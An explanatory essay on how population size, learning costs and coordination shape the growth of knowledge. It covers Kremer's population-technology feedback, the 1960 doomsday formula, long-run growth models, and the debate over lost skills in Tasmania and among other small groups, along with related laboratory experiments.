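In Mesoudi's second model, each person has 1,000 units of effort to spend in a lifetime and must learn a series of techniques in order. Copying a technique takes 5 units. Each attempt to invent the next one takes 10, and about half of these attempts fail. Someone who inherits 100 techniques spends 500 units learning them and has enough left for 50 attempts. Someone who inherits 200 uses all 1,000 units learning them, so progress stops.

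A larger population still helps up to a point, because someone is more likely to find the best version of each technique. When learners could pick the best version of every technique, this benefit ran out at about 100 people, because there were only 100 versions to choose from and adding people didn't give anyone more time to learn.

Easier learning raises the limit on accumulated knowledge. When Mesoudi let accumulated knowledge reduce the effort needed to learn and invent, as printing and better instruments might, progress started slowly, took off and then levelled off. It levelled off because he did not let the effort needed for either fall below 1 unit. If learning had required no effort, techniques would have accumulated without limit.

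Mathematics fits this model fairly well, since students learn much of it in the order it was discovered. According to Mesoudi, British students at master's level learn no mathematics discovered after about 1900. But students can skip some of the history, such as the Babylonians' base-60 numbers, and later specialise in one branch. In the model, two people can't each learn half of the techniques and work together. Without that restriction, knowledge need not have a fixed ceiling, although each researcher would still have more to learn.

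### The cost of working together

Specialists have to coordinate, but Benjamin Jones assumes that this takes no time or effort. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks described the problem of coordination in programming teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of pairs who may need to communicate.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair has to meet for half an hour.

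| People | Pairs | Hours each person has left | Total hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 45 | 35.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 30.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 20.5 | 820 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 0.5 | 40 |

Going from 10 to 20 people adds 72 percent to the hours left for research, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. Going from 20 to 40 adds only 34 percent, a λ of about 0.4. Eighty people do as much research as one person working alone. On these assumptions, λ falls as the group grows and eventually becomes negative.

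Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If the eighty people form eight teams of ten, and each team sends one representative to meet the others, 388 pairs have to meet instead of 3,160. The teams then know less about each other's work, so they are more likely to duplicate it, which also lowers λ.

If a laboratory puts more people on a problem to solve it sooner, λ includes the effect of the extra meetings. But if it needs more people because each specialist now knows a smaller share of the field, that effect counts towards β, because the meetings increase with the stock of ideas. Larger teams can therefore slow research even if the total number of researchers hasn't changed.

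### Lower levels and slower growth

Long-run growth in Charles Jones's equation is λn/β, so a loss or delay permanently slows growth only if it changes λ, n or β. Otherwise, it lowers only the level of the idea stock. The table starts from the earlier example, with λ at 1, β at 3 and the number of researchers growing by 6 percent a year.

| Change | Long-run growth | Idea stock compared with no change |
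|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | the same |
| People lose 1% of the stock every year | 2% | 13% smaller |
| Research careers become 19% shorter, once | 2% | 7% smaller |
| Coordination costs lower λ to 0.8 | 1.6% | falls ever further behind |
| Narrower expertise raises β to 4 | 1.5% | falls ever further behind |

When people begin losing 1 percent of the stock of knowledge each year, growth drops from 2 percent to 1. It then climbs back to 2 percent because progress is easier with a smaller stock, so researchers eventually add 3 percent a year. This recovery depends on diminishing returns. In Romer's equation, which has none, the same losses permanently lower growth by one percentage point.

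A constant delay also lowers the level of productivity without slowing its growth. If people always work with the ideas of ten years ago, and ideas grow by 2 percent a year, productivity is 18 percent lower than it would be without the delay. Training slows growth only while it is getting longer. If the age at which researchers finish training rose from 23 by a year every decade, growth would at first fall from 2 percent to about 1.9 percent. The effect would increase as careers got shorter than the initial 42 years, since each lost year would be a larger share of a career.

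Losses matter much more if the number of researchers stays the same. Suppose the researchers at first add 2 percent a year to the stock of knowledge and people lose 1 percent, with β still at 3. The stock would keep growing slowly forever without the losses, but with them it stops growing when it is 26 percent larger than at the start. By then progress is twice as hard, so the researchers add only 1 percent a year, which just replaces what people lose.

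## Population and output over the long run

In Charles Jones's equation, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Nobody counted researchers before modern times, so economists who study earlier periods use total population instead, assuming that a roughly constant share of people will come up with something new. They also use population as a measure of technology. In a poor farming society, better crops let the population grow until income per person falls back to where it started. This was Thomas Malthus's theory, and if it holds, a region that comes to support more people on the same land must have better technology than before.

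*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) collects estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The table groups them into longer periods. The last row uses the current UN estimate of about 8.3 billion, reported in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.125 → 4 | 0.0004% |
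| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 → 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 → 170 | 0.07% |
| 1–1600 | 170 → 545 | 0.07% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 → 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 → 1,625 | 0.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 → 2,516 | 0.9% |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 → 5,333 | 1.9% |
| 1990–2026 | 5,333 → 8,300 | 1.2% |

The growth rate of the world's population rose several thousand-fold. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an article for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

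Income per person in the richest economies grew at a steadier rate than world population. Jones describes steady 2 percent growth for the United States, which continued while world population growth climbed to its peak and then halved.

### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that animals in a crowded space mostly compete, but people can communicate and work together, so a larger human population might grow faster than a smaller one. Their formula was

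N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where N is the population and "years left" counts down to a date in late 2026, when the population becomes infinite. Since the exponent is almost 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The authors named the day as Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), as the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

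| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 |
| October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, about halfway to the date. But the growth rate had dropped below the one the formula required by the mid-1970s, and according to *End of the world in 2026?*, actual population diverged from the formula's curve around 2000. For October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 200 times the actual population.

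The formula had matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of 7 percent, but it was a poor guide to the next two generations. Von Foerster and his colleagues had partly expected this. They predicted that unless the average family shrank to slightly more than two children, people would be squeezed to death by crowding rather than starve. The world average is now about 2.2 children.

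### Kremer's test

Kremer explained the formula in economic terms, using the population feedback described earlier. If each person is equally likely to invent something and technology limits population, a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

He tested this with a regression, which finds the straight line that best relates two quantities. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory predicts. The slope hardly changed when he left out the periods before 200 BC.

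Long periods can reasonably get more weight than short ones, because the effects of plagues and wars average out over a long period. With that weighting, the fit looks weaker and population accounts for 62 percent of the variation, but the slope is still about half a percentage point per billion people. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes from 0.5 to 0.8.

Early population figures are very uncertain. Estimates for years after 200 BC rest partly on Roman and Chinese censuses, and earlier ones rest on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer argued that random errors would hide the pattern he found, in which larger populations grow faster. If historians put the population of some year too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly. He also checked whether the historians had assumed accelerating growth in their estimates. Their writing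 suggested that they instead thought population jumped after a great invention such as farming and then levelled off.

A harder problem is that many other things rose along with population. Kremer found that a variable growing exponentially with the calendar year could, for some growth rates, replace population in the regression. He thought few economic quantities had grown that way for so long, but the time series alone can't rule out another cause that strengthened over the millennia.

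### Regions cut off by rising seas

For a second test, Kremer compared regions that had lost contact. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the sea covered land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small island of Flinders. If all had similar technology and population density at the time, the larger regions had more people, and so more potential inventors. Those regions should therefore have had more advanced technology and denser populations by 1500.

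| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer's ranking of the regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the four regions that still had people would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

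This comparison avoids the problem with the time series. The same number of years passed in every region, so a cause that merely strengthened with time would not favour the Old World over Tasmania. But odds of 1 in 24 are modest evidence, and they assume that no other difference between the regions mattered. The regions also differed in climate, soil and which plants and animals people could domesticate. The population densities are less clear than the technology ranking. On these figures, Tasmania may have been more crowded than mainland Australia, although Kremer's estimate for the mainland is at the low end of those available.

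### Three phases or one accelerating process

In Kremer's theory, growth speeds up continuously. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead fitted two million years of world output with three phases, which he called hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate. Output grew about a hundred times as fast in each phase as in the one before, and each phase multiplied it by a few hundred.

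In his preferred version, a formula combines the phases, and he uses the data to estimate how easily one replaces another. Farming turned out to be a substitute for hunting, but industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution a smoother transition than the agricultural one.

Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. An economy that grows by 4 percent a year doubles in about 18 years, so one growing a hundred times faster would double in about nine weeks. The evidence is weak because it includes only two earlier transitions.

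*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) returned to a model of continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate of world output depends on its level, and added random shocks with lasting effects. The model therefore produces a range of possible paths instead of a single curve. When it was fitted to output since 10,000 BC, output was nearly certain to explode to infinity, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman considered infinite output implausible and found that adding natural resources to the model removes it, in which case growth can explode and then collapse.

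In the 2026 version, Roodman contrasts this with the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. The median year is still 2047. Most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what Roodman's model predicts, but only about a fifth would if the model described the shocks correctly. The recorded history is smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because historians fill the gaps between their estimates with smooth curves.

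The two models also differ on the last 150 years. Hanson's model predicts long periods of steady growth within a phase, whereas in Roodman's such a period has to be a run of bad luck. Roodman conceded in his 2020 draft that a model with more variables might reproduce it better. Steady growth in one country doesn't settle which model is right, because both describe total world output, which also rises when population grows and when poor countries catch up. Income in the United States can grow steadily while the world economy as a whole grows faster.

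Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to tell a smooth acceleration from a few jumps. Output figures add little independent evidence. Hanson adapted a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had joined modern output data to older population estimates, so the early output figures largely repeat the population data.

Kremer's own numbers support Garfinkel's point. Population grew by about 0.07 percent a year both from 5000 BC to AD 1 and from AD 1 to 1600, although it was 34 times as large at the start of the second period as at the start of the first. It grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before. Up to 1600, the data look like a jump after the arrival of farming followed by 6,600 years of roughly exponential growth.

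Defenders of continuous acceleration can reply that shocks hid it. Kremer points to the decline of Rome, the Mongol conquests (which cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million) and the Black Death (which killed a third of Europe's people). With shocks that large, a feedback process could easily run for a thousand years without visibly speeding up. This defence is fair, but it also means those centuries provide little evidence for the feedback.

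They can also reply that growth has certainly risen, even if the data are bad. At 1 percent a year, two people would have 8.3 billion descendants in about 2,200 years, so population must have grown far more slowly for most of human existence. Income growth must also have risen. US income per person was $3,000 in 1870, and if it had always grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been about $2 a year in 1500, which nobody could live on. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* uses this kind of argument to give explosive growth some probability without relying on any specific model of the past.

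Such arguments establish that growth rates rose, but not whether they rose continuously or in jumps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that modern growth could be fast because of continuous acceleration or because a new kind of growth began, in which case another might follow. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether we should expect the next acceleration to build gradually from present trends or to arrive with little sign of it in those trends.

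### The demographic transition

The recent slowdown in population growth is the best-measured part of the record. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* describes the *demographic transition* as the historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families. Death rates usually fall before birth rates do, so population grows quickly in between.

Kremer extended his model to explain why population growth eventually slows. When technology improves slowly, births keep up with it and income per person stays low. But population growth has a maximum rate, and once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise. If people with high incomes choose smaller families, population growth eventually falls. In this account, the feedback between population and technology ends because it has made technology improve fast enough to raise incomes. According to Kremer's regression, a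 population of 8.3 billion should be growing by more than 4 percent a year, but it is growing by about 1 percent.

Income may not fully explain falling birth rates. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick find that birth rates are now also falling quickly among poorer and less educated people and in sub-Saharan Africa, as the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Whatever the cause, better technology no longer brings more people, which breaks the population feedback.

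This break is a better explanation for why growth stopped accelerating than for why income growth didn't slow. Income growth held up because temporary gains, such as more schooling and a rising share of people in research, made up for slower population growth.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then edge down to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Budget cuts have pushed the next edition into 2027, according to [Re]Group Weekly's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, so these are still the UN's latest projections. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a much earlier and lower peak of 9 billion in 2056.

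Even on the UN's figures, population will grow by an average of less than 0.4 percent a year until it peaks. If the number of researchers grew at that rate, with λ at 1 and β at 3, ideas would eventually grow by about 0.13 percent a year.

### If population shrinks

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones used growth theory to work out a bleaker outlook for the period after population peaks. Many models assume that population grows or stays constant, but it will shrink if women keep having fewer children than it takes to replace their generation. If women have 1.5 children on average and replacement takes 2.1, each generation is 29 percent smaller than the last. With 30 years between generations, the population shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year.

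Suppose the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year forever. All the research that they and their successors will ever do then adds up to 100 years of work by today's researchers, because the yearly amounts get smaller and their sum is finite. If λ is 1, the idea stock therefore stops at the level that today's researchers would reach in a century if their number stayed the same. In general, with g₀ for today's growth rate and m for the rate at which researchers decline, it approaches

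final stock / present stock = (1 + βg₀/λm)^(1/β)

The table starts from a stock of 100 that is growing by 2 percent a year, with λ at 1.

| Yearly decline in researchers | Final stock if β = 3 | Final stock if β = 0 (Romer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 235 | 5,460 |
| 1% | 191 | 739 |
| 2% | 159 | 272 |

The stock of ideas would grow without limit in both columns if the number of researchers stayed constant, but it has a ceiling if that number shrinks, even in Romer's model, where ideas never get harder to find. Diminishing returns make the ceiling much lower. As the stock nears its ceiling, living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

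None of this would happen soon. The UN projects that the population will fall by only about 1 percent between the 2080s and 2100, and a rising share of people in research could offset a falling population for a while. The result also assumes that birth rates stay low forever, which no one can know. But Jones found that even the best possible policy on births and research can leave a society on the path to the Empty Planet if the society adopts it too late.

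## Skills lost in small groups: field records and laboratory tests

In Joseph Henrich's model of copying, a small population can lose skills, whereas in Charles Jones's Empty Planet, a shrinking population keeps everything it already knows. Researchers have looked for such losses in Tasmania (the case that motivated Henrich's model), on other islands, among hunter-gatherers and in laboratory games.

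### Tasmania

About 34,000 years ago, people walked to Tasmania across land that is now under the sea. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and left a strait, now 200 kilometres wide, between the island and the Australian mainland. The Tasmanians then had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived.

The British began colonising Tasmania in 1803, and disease, violence and forced removal devastated the Aboriginal population. Thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians are alive today, although colonial writers declared them extinct. Many are descended from women who lived on the islands of Bass Strait. Aboriginal Tasmanian communities have reconstructed a language, palawa kani, from old word lists.

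The archaeologist Rhys Jones, whose excavations supplied much of the evidence, called what happened to the islanders' ancestors a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejected that idea. In his model, all human groups have the same mental abilities, and differences in their tools result from differences in the number of people a learner could copy.

European visitors recorded about 24 kinds of Tasmanian tool, compared with hundreds among the people across the strait on the Australian mainland. The Tasmanians had no nets, fish-hooks, barbed spears, spear-throwers or boomerangs. Mainlanders may have invented some of these tools after Tasmania was separated from the mainland, so their absence alone doesn't show that the Tasmanians lost anything.

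Bone tools are better evidence, because Tasmanians had made them for at least 15,000 years before they stopped. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappeared around the same time. Fish had earlier supplied a fifth of the meat people ate, by one estimate, yet the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish.

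Henrich thinks that Tasmanians may also have lost the skill of making warm clothing. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the bone tools to make clothes, but by the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins tied over their shoulders and rubbed grease and ochre on their bare skin. Meanwhile, their stone tools improved slightly. Henrich's model predicts this mixture of loss and improvement if the rising sea left too few learners to maintain the harder skills but enough for the easier ones.

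Other researchers had argued that Tasmanians did without these things because of the climate. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees further south in similar wind and cold. The Fuegians hunted seals and birds as the Tasmanians did, but with bows, nets and barbed spears, and they sewed capes and built bark canoes with proper paddles. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

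About 5,500 Tiwi lived on two tropical islands 50 kilometres off Australia's north coast and had little contact with the mainland. When the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt counted the parts in the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the fewest. Isolation was therefore associated with simple tools in a warm climate as well as a cold one, though this is based on only a handful of cases.

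Henrich also considered pure chance as an explanation. In a small group, a technique can disappear because the few people who use it happen to have no pupils. But chance should remove easy techniques as readily as hard ones, and someone should have reinvented bone tools and fishing during the more than 3,000 years they were missing.

### What the archaeologists dispute

Vaesen and colleagues, who include an archaeologist of Tasmania, accept only one of these losses. They write that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and stringing necklaces of pierced shells. They also passed on many songs, dances and stories, which must have been harder to learn than making a bone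 point.

This is a serious problem for Henrich's explanation, because a group with too few learners should have lost the hardest skills first. The two sides also disagree about how hard some of the skills were. Henrich describes the Tasmanians' boats as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming, whereas Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy bark canoes.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that a tool is often useful only with others. If nobody can make a bowstring, bows are useless, and people will soon stop making arrows too. Bone points could have disappeared in the same way, because people no longer knew how to make the clothes that required them. That would answer the objection to the theory, but archaeologists can hardly check it because the clothes were made of skins, which rot.

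The fishing evidence is weaker than it looks. One archaeologist suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. If so, Tasmanians may never have fished much. Henrich reasonably asks why seal bones would then continue to the end of the record when fish bones don't, but he concedes that the dispute is open and says that his argument doesn't depend on the fishing evidence.

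Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because they had better ways to get food. Around that time, large areas of scrub were turning into grassland, which offered more food, and people were moving into new territory. This expansion suggests that they weren't losing the ability to feed themselves. Even on Henrich's reading, the loss was extremely slow, since people were still making bone tools at least 6,500 years after the sea cut them off.

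### The Polar Inuit

Skills can disappear much faster when the people who hold them die together. The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-west Greenland numbered a few hundred at most. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) report in *The Cultural Niche* that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the group's oldest and most knowledgeable members. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the leister, a pronged fishing spear. They also stopped building the long entrance tunnels that keep a snow house warm.

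They knew that these tools existed and had good reason to want them. Without kayaks they couldn't hunt seals in open water, and without bows it was hard to kill caribou. Yet they did not reinvent the tools. They lived without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them how to make the tools again.

The dates do not fit this account neatly. The British explorer John Ross met the Polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they had no boats, so they had probably lost the kayak before the 1820s. The climate had also been cold for centuries, and kayaks are less useful where the sea is frozen for most of the year. The return of the tools is better documented than their loss. The Polar Inuit learned the skills within a few years of the arrival of people who already had them, which suggests that they had lacked somebody to copy.

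Some Pacific islanders also lost the skill of building seagoing canoes. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who found in the early twentieth century that the people of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo rafts, although their ancestors must have arrived in seagoing canoes. Their neighbours on the Banks Islands had lost the skill too, but had begun to recover it by the middle of the nineteenth century. Rivers found that both groups had the raw materials for canoes. Henrich admits, though, that the evidence isn't detailed enough to choose between explanations for the loss.

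### Counting tools

Single cases are hard to interpret because something other than population may have changed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of tool each society used to get food from the sea and rated how much contact it had with other islands. Since all ten fished in similar ways, differences in climate and diet should matter less than in a worldwide sample.

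| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | high | 33 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that a society with twice as many people has about 21 percent more kinds of tool. Population accounts for 65 percent of the variation, or about half without Hawaii, which is far larger than the rest. Contact seems to matter as well. Four of the five societies with high contact have more kinds of tool than the line predicts, and four of the five with low contact have fewer. Larger societies also tend to have tools with more parts.

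Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same relationship among 40 farming and herding peoples. Larger groups had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones.

Mark Collard got different results for hunter-gatherers. In 2005 he and two colleagues compared 20 groups from around the world and found that toolkits depended on the risk of running out of food, but detected no effect of population size. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people have more reason to make a special harpoon for each kind of prey. In *Risk, Mobility or Population Size?* (2013), Collard and other colleagues counted every kind of object and technique used by groups in western North America, including those unrelated to food. Technology differed between groups with drier and wetter dry seasons, but larger groups didn't have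 richer technology than smaller ones.

### The dispute of 2016

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as climate or how often people moved camp. Only the two described above, of Pacific islanders and of farmers and herders, supported an effect of population. Those two results might have another explanation, since larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also has to farm and hunt, and neither study took this into account.

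Henrich and colleagues replied that the tally counted much the same data several times and included one study that had tested nothing. They objected mainly to how the studies measured population. Henrich's model uses the number of people who can learn from each other, whereas the hunter-gatherer studies used the number of people an ethnographer had listed under one name. Nine of the groups in the North American sample were Shoshone, who married across group lines and met for rituals every year. Several Californian groups traded with each other using shell money. Similarly, counting the tools in separate American cities would reveal little about population, because all the cities buy from the same makers.

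The population figures Collard used were poor. For 15 of the groups, Henrich and colleagues found estimates from an author who had checked the quality of the sources. Only one of these estimates matched Collard's figure. For the Northern Foothill Yokuts, Collard's source gives 360 people and the other gives 3,900. Errors of this size can hide a real relationship.

These are good reasons to give the null results less weight, but they don't turn those results into support for the theory. If any null result can be blamed on counting the wrong population, researchers need a way to identify the right one in advance. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) found that this is difficult. If many people learn from one teacher, the effective population can be much smaller than the number of people, and contact between groups raises it on one definition but not on another.

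Languages may offer a cleaner test than tools, because people who speak different languages can't easily borrow each other's words. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. They also cite work showing that cities with larger populations produce more patents. But modern cities also differ in specialists, universities and wealth, so patents are weak evidence about copying.

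Henrich and colleagues also answered the objection that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. They argued that people learn from their parents first and later copy someone better if they find one. In one study in the Congo Basin, people said that they had learned food taboos from their parents, but when the researcher compared adults' taboos with their parents' taboos, the two often differed. Interviews may therefore understate how much people learn from those other than their parents. Vaesen himself had concluded four years earlier, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, that Henrich's model largely held under different assumptions.

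Henrich had asked for measurements of the quantities in his model, and there is now some evidence from Tonga. The anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women there who were learning a weaving technique that the islanders had lost after European contact and were reconstructing from an old museum specimen. The women's skill followed the lopsided Gumbel curve that Henrich had assumed, and Bell used it to estimate the copying loss and the spread between learners. He concluded that the skill could plausibly decline again if the teachers weren't good enough. His study covers only one craft on one island.

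Neither side settled the Tasmanian case. Henrich and colleagues left it for a separate paper, arguing that little in the theory depends on a single example. The anthropologist Dwight Read had already argued in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that the model contradicts what we know about hunter-gatherers' tools and that the Tasmanian data don't support it. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) said they had never denied that population size matters to culture, but objected to archaeologists using it to explain particular changes in the past.

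The disagreement is therefore smaller than the tone of the exchange suggests. A group can become too small or too isolated to keep a skill. Judging whether this explains a given gap in the archaeological record requires local evidence, which is usually limited. Michael Kremer's comparison of isolated regions has too few cases to settle the question.

### A cure that people wrote down and still lost

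Large literate societies can also lose knowledge. Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) describes the best-known example, the cure for scurvy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

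In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. People used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely and assumed that any sour juice would prevent scurvy. Lime juice is only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice, and exposure to air and copper pipes destroyed much of its vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors usually reached fresh food before they fell ill.

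Scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition of 1875 that carried lime juice. Many doctors came to doubt that citrus had ever worked, and some blamed tainted meat instead. Scurvy also struck Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition in 1902. Researchers could begin to sort out the confusion only after 1907, when two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that they could give guinea pigs scurvy by restricting their diet. Researchers could then test one food against another.

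Lind's book remained in libraries and preserved the advice to take citrus juice, but nobody knew about vitamin C, so nobody could tell which changes to the recipe were safe. The navy had tens of thousands of sailors and many surgeons, so a shortage of people did not cause this loss. But for decades almost none of them went on a voyage long enough to show whether the juice still worked.

### Experiments on group size

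Laboratory experiments avoid the main problem with the field record, because the researcher decides how many people can learn from each other. In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and three colleagues put players into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for a computer game. Everyone first watched a demonstration of how to make an arrowhead, which was easy, and a fishing net, which was harder but earned more if it succeeded. In each round, players chose which to make. They could see how well the others in their group had done and copy one player's method.

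Larger groups preserved more of what they had seen in the demonstrations and improved on it more often. They were also more likely to keep making both tools, while small groups tended to lose the net and make only the arrowhead. Henrich described this kind of loss, and it happened even though players could copy anyone they liked. But nobody died or retired during the game, so the experiment shows that a small group can lose a difficult technique but doesn't measure how quickly a real society would lose one over generations.

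In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and three colleagues passed tasks through ten generations of new participants. Each participant learned from the previous generation, did the task and left instructions for the next. Some could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. In the first experiment, participants had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Results improved over the generations when participants had five teachers, but not when they had one. By the last generation, everyone with five teachers did better than anyone with one.

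The first generation in the second experiment were trained to tie a set of difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster among those with only one teacher. Each generation had five people in both conditions, so the experiment shows the benefit of having more people to learn from, rather than the effect of group size. A small population could also get that benefit by keeping in touch with its neighbours.

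Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no such benefit in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (2010). Their participants made paper aeroplanes after watching one, two or three others make theirs. The planes flew further in later generations, but watching more people make them didn't help. Henrich and colleagues think the task was too easy, because a beginner can copy a paper aeroplane from a single example.

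Their explanation fits Henrich's equation only in part. An easy task has a small copying loss, so even a tiny group should improve. But the equation also implies that learners with three people to copy should improve faster than learners with one, however easy the task is. Task difficulty can explain the null result if the planes were already close to the best anyone could fold in a few minutes, because extra teachers would have had little to add.

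A larger experiment makes that harder to believe. In *Increasing Population Size Can Inhibit Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Nicolas Fay and three colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper aeroplanes after seeing one, two or four earlier ones. Planes improved over the generations only when people saw a single earlier plane. The larger sets contained better planes, but the researchers suggest that people had too much to remember and became worse at picking out and copying the best design.

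Henrich's model leaves this out because its learners find the best person without effort. If comparing experts takes time, or if learners can't tell which one is best, extra experts help less and may even get in the way. Being able to choose whom to learn from seems to matter a lot. Bill Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Cognitive Algorithms Preserved by Selective Social Learning in Experimental Populations*, asked 3,450 people to put hidden items in order with as few comparisons as possible, and passed their methods down through twelve generations. Complex methods survived when learners could choose whom to learn from. When they couldn't, simpler, less efficient methods often replaced the complex ones, even though the populations were the same size.

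### When less contact is better

In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd tested whether a group does best when everyone can learn from everyone, as we would expect if more teachers usually help. Their players combined ingredients on a computer to make a remedy for a virus. In some groups of six, all the players could see each other's results. In others, the six worked in pairs and saw new people's results only when players moved between the pairs.

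The ingredients offered two separate lines of improvement, and the most valuable remedies required products of both. In the fully connected groups, players copied whoever did well early, and soon all six were working on the same line. The partly connected groups explored more widely, and when players moved, they could combine what different pairs had found. These groups produced complex remedies that no fully connected group made.

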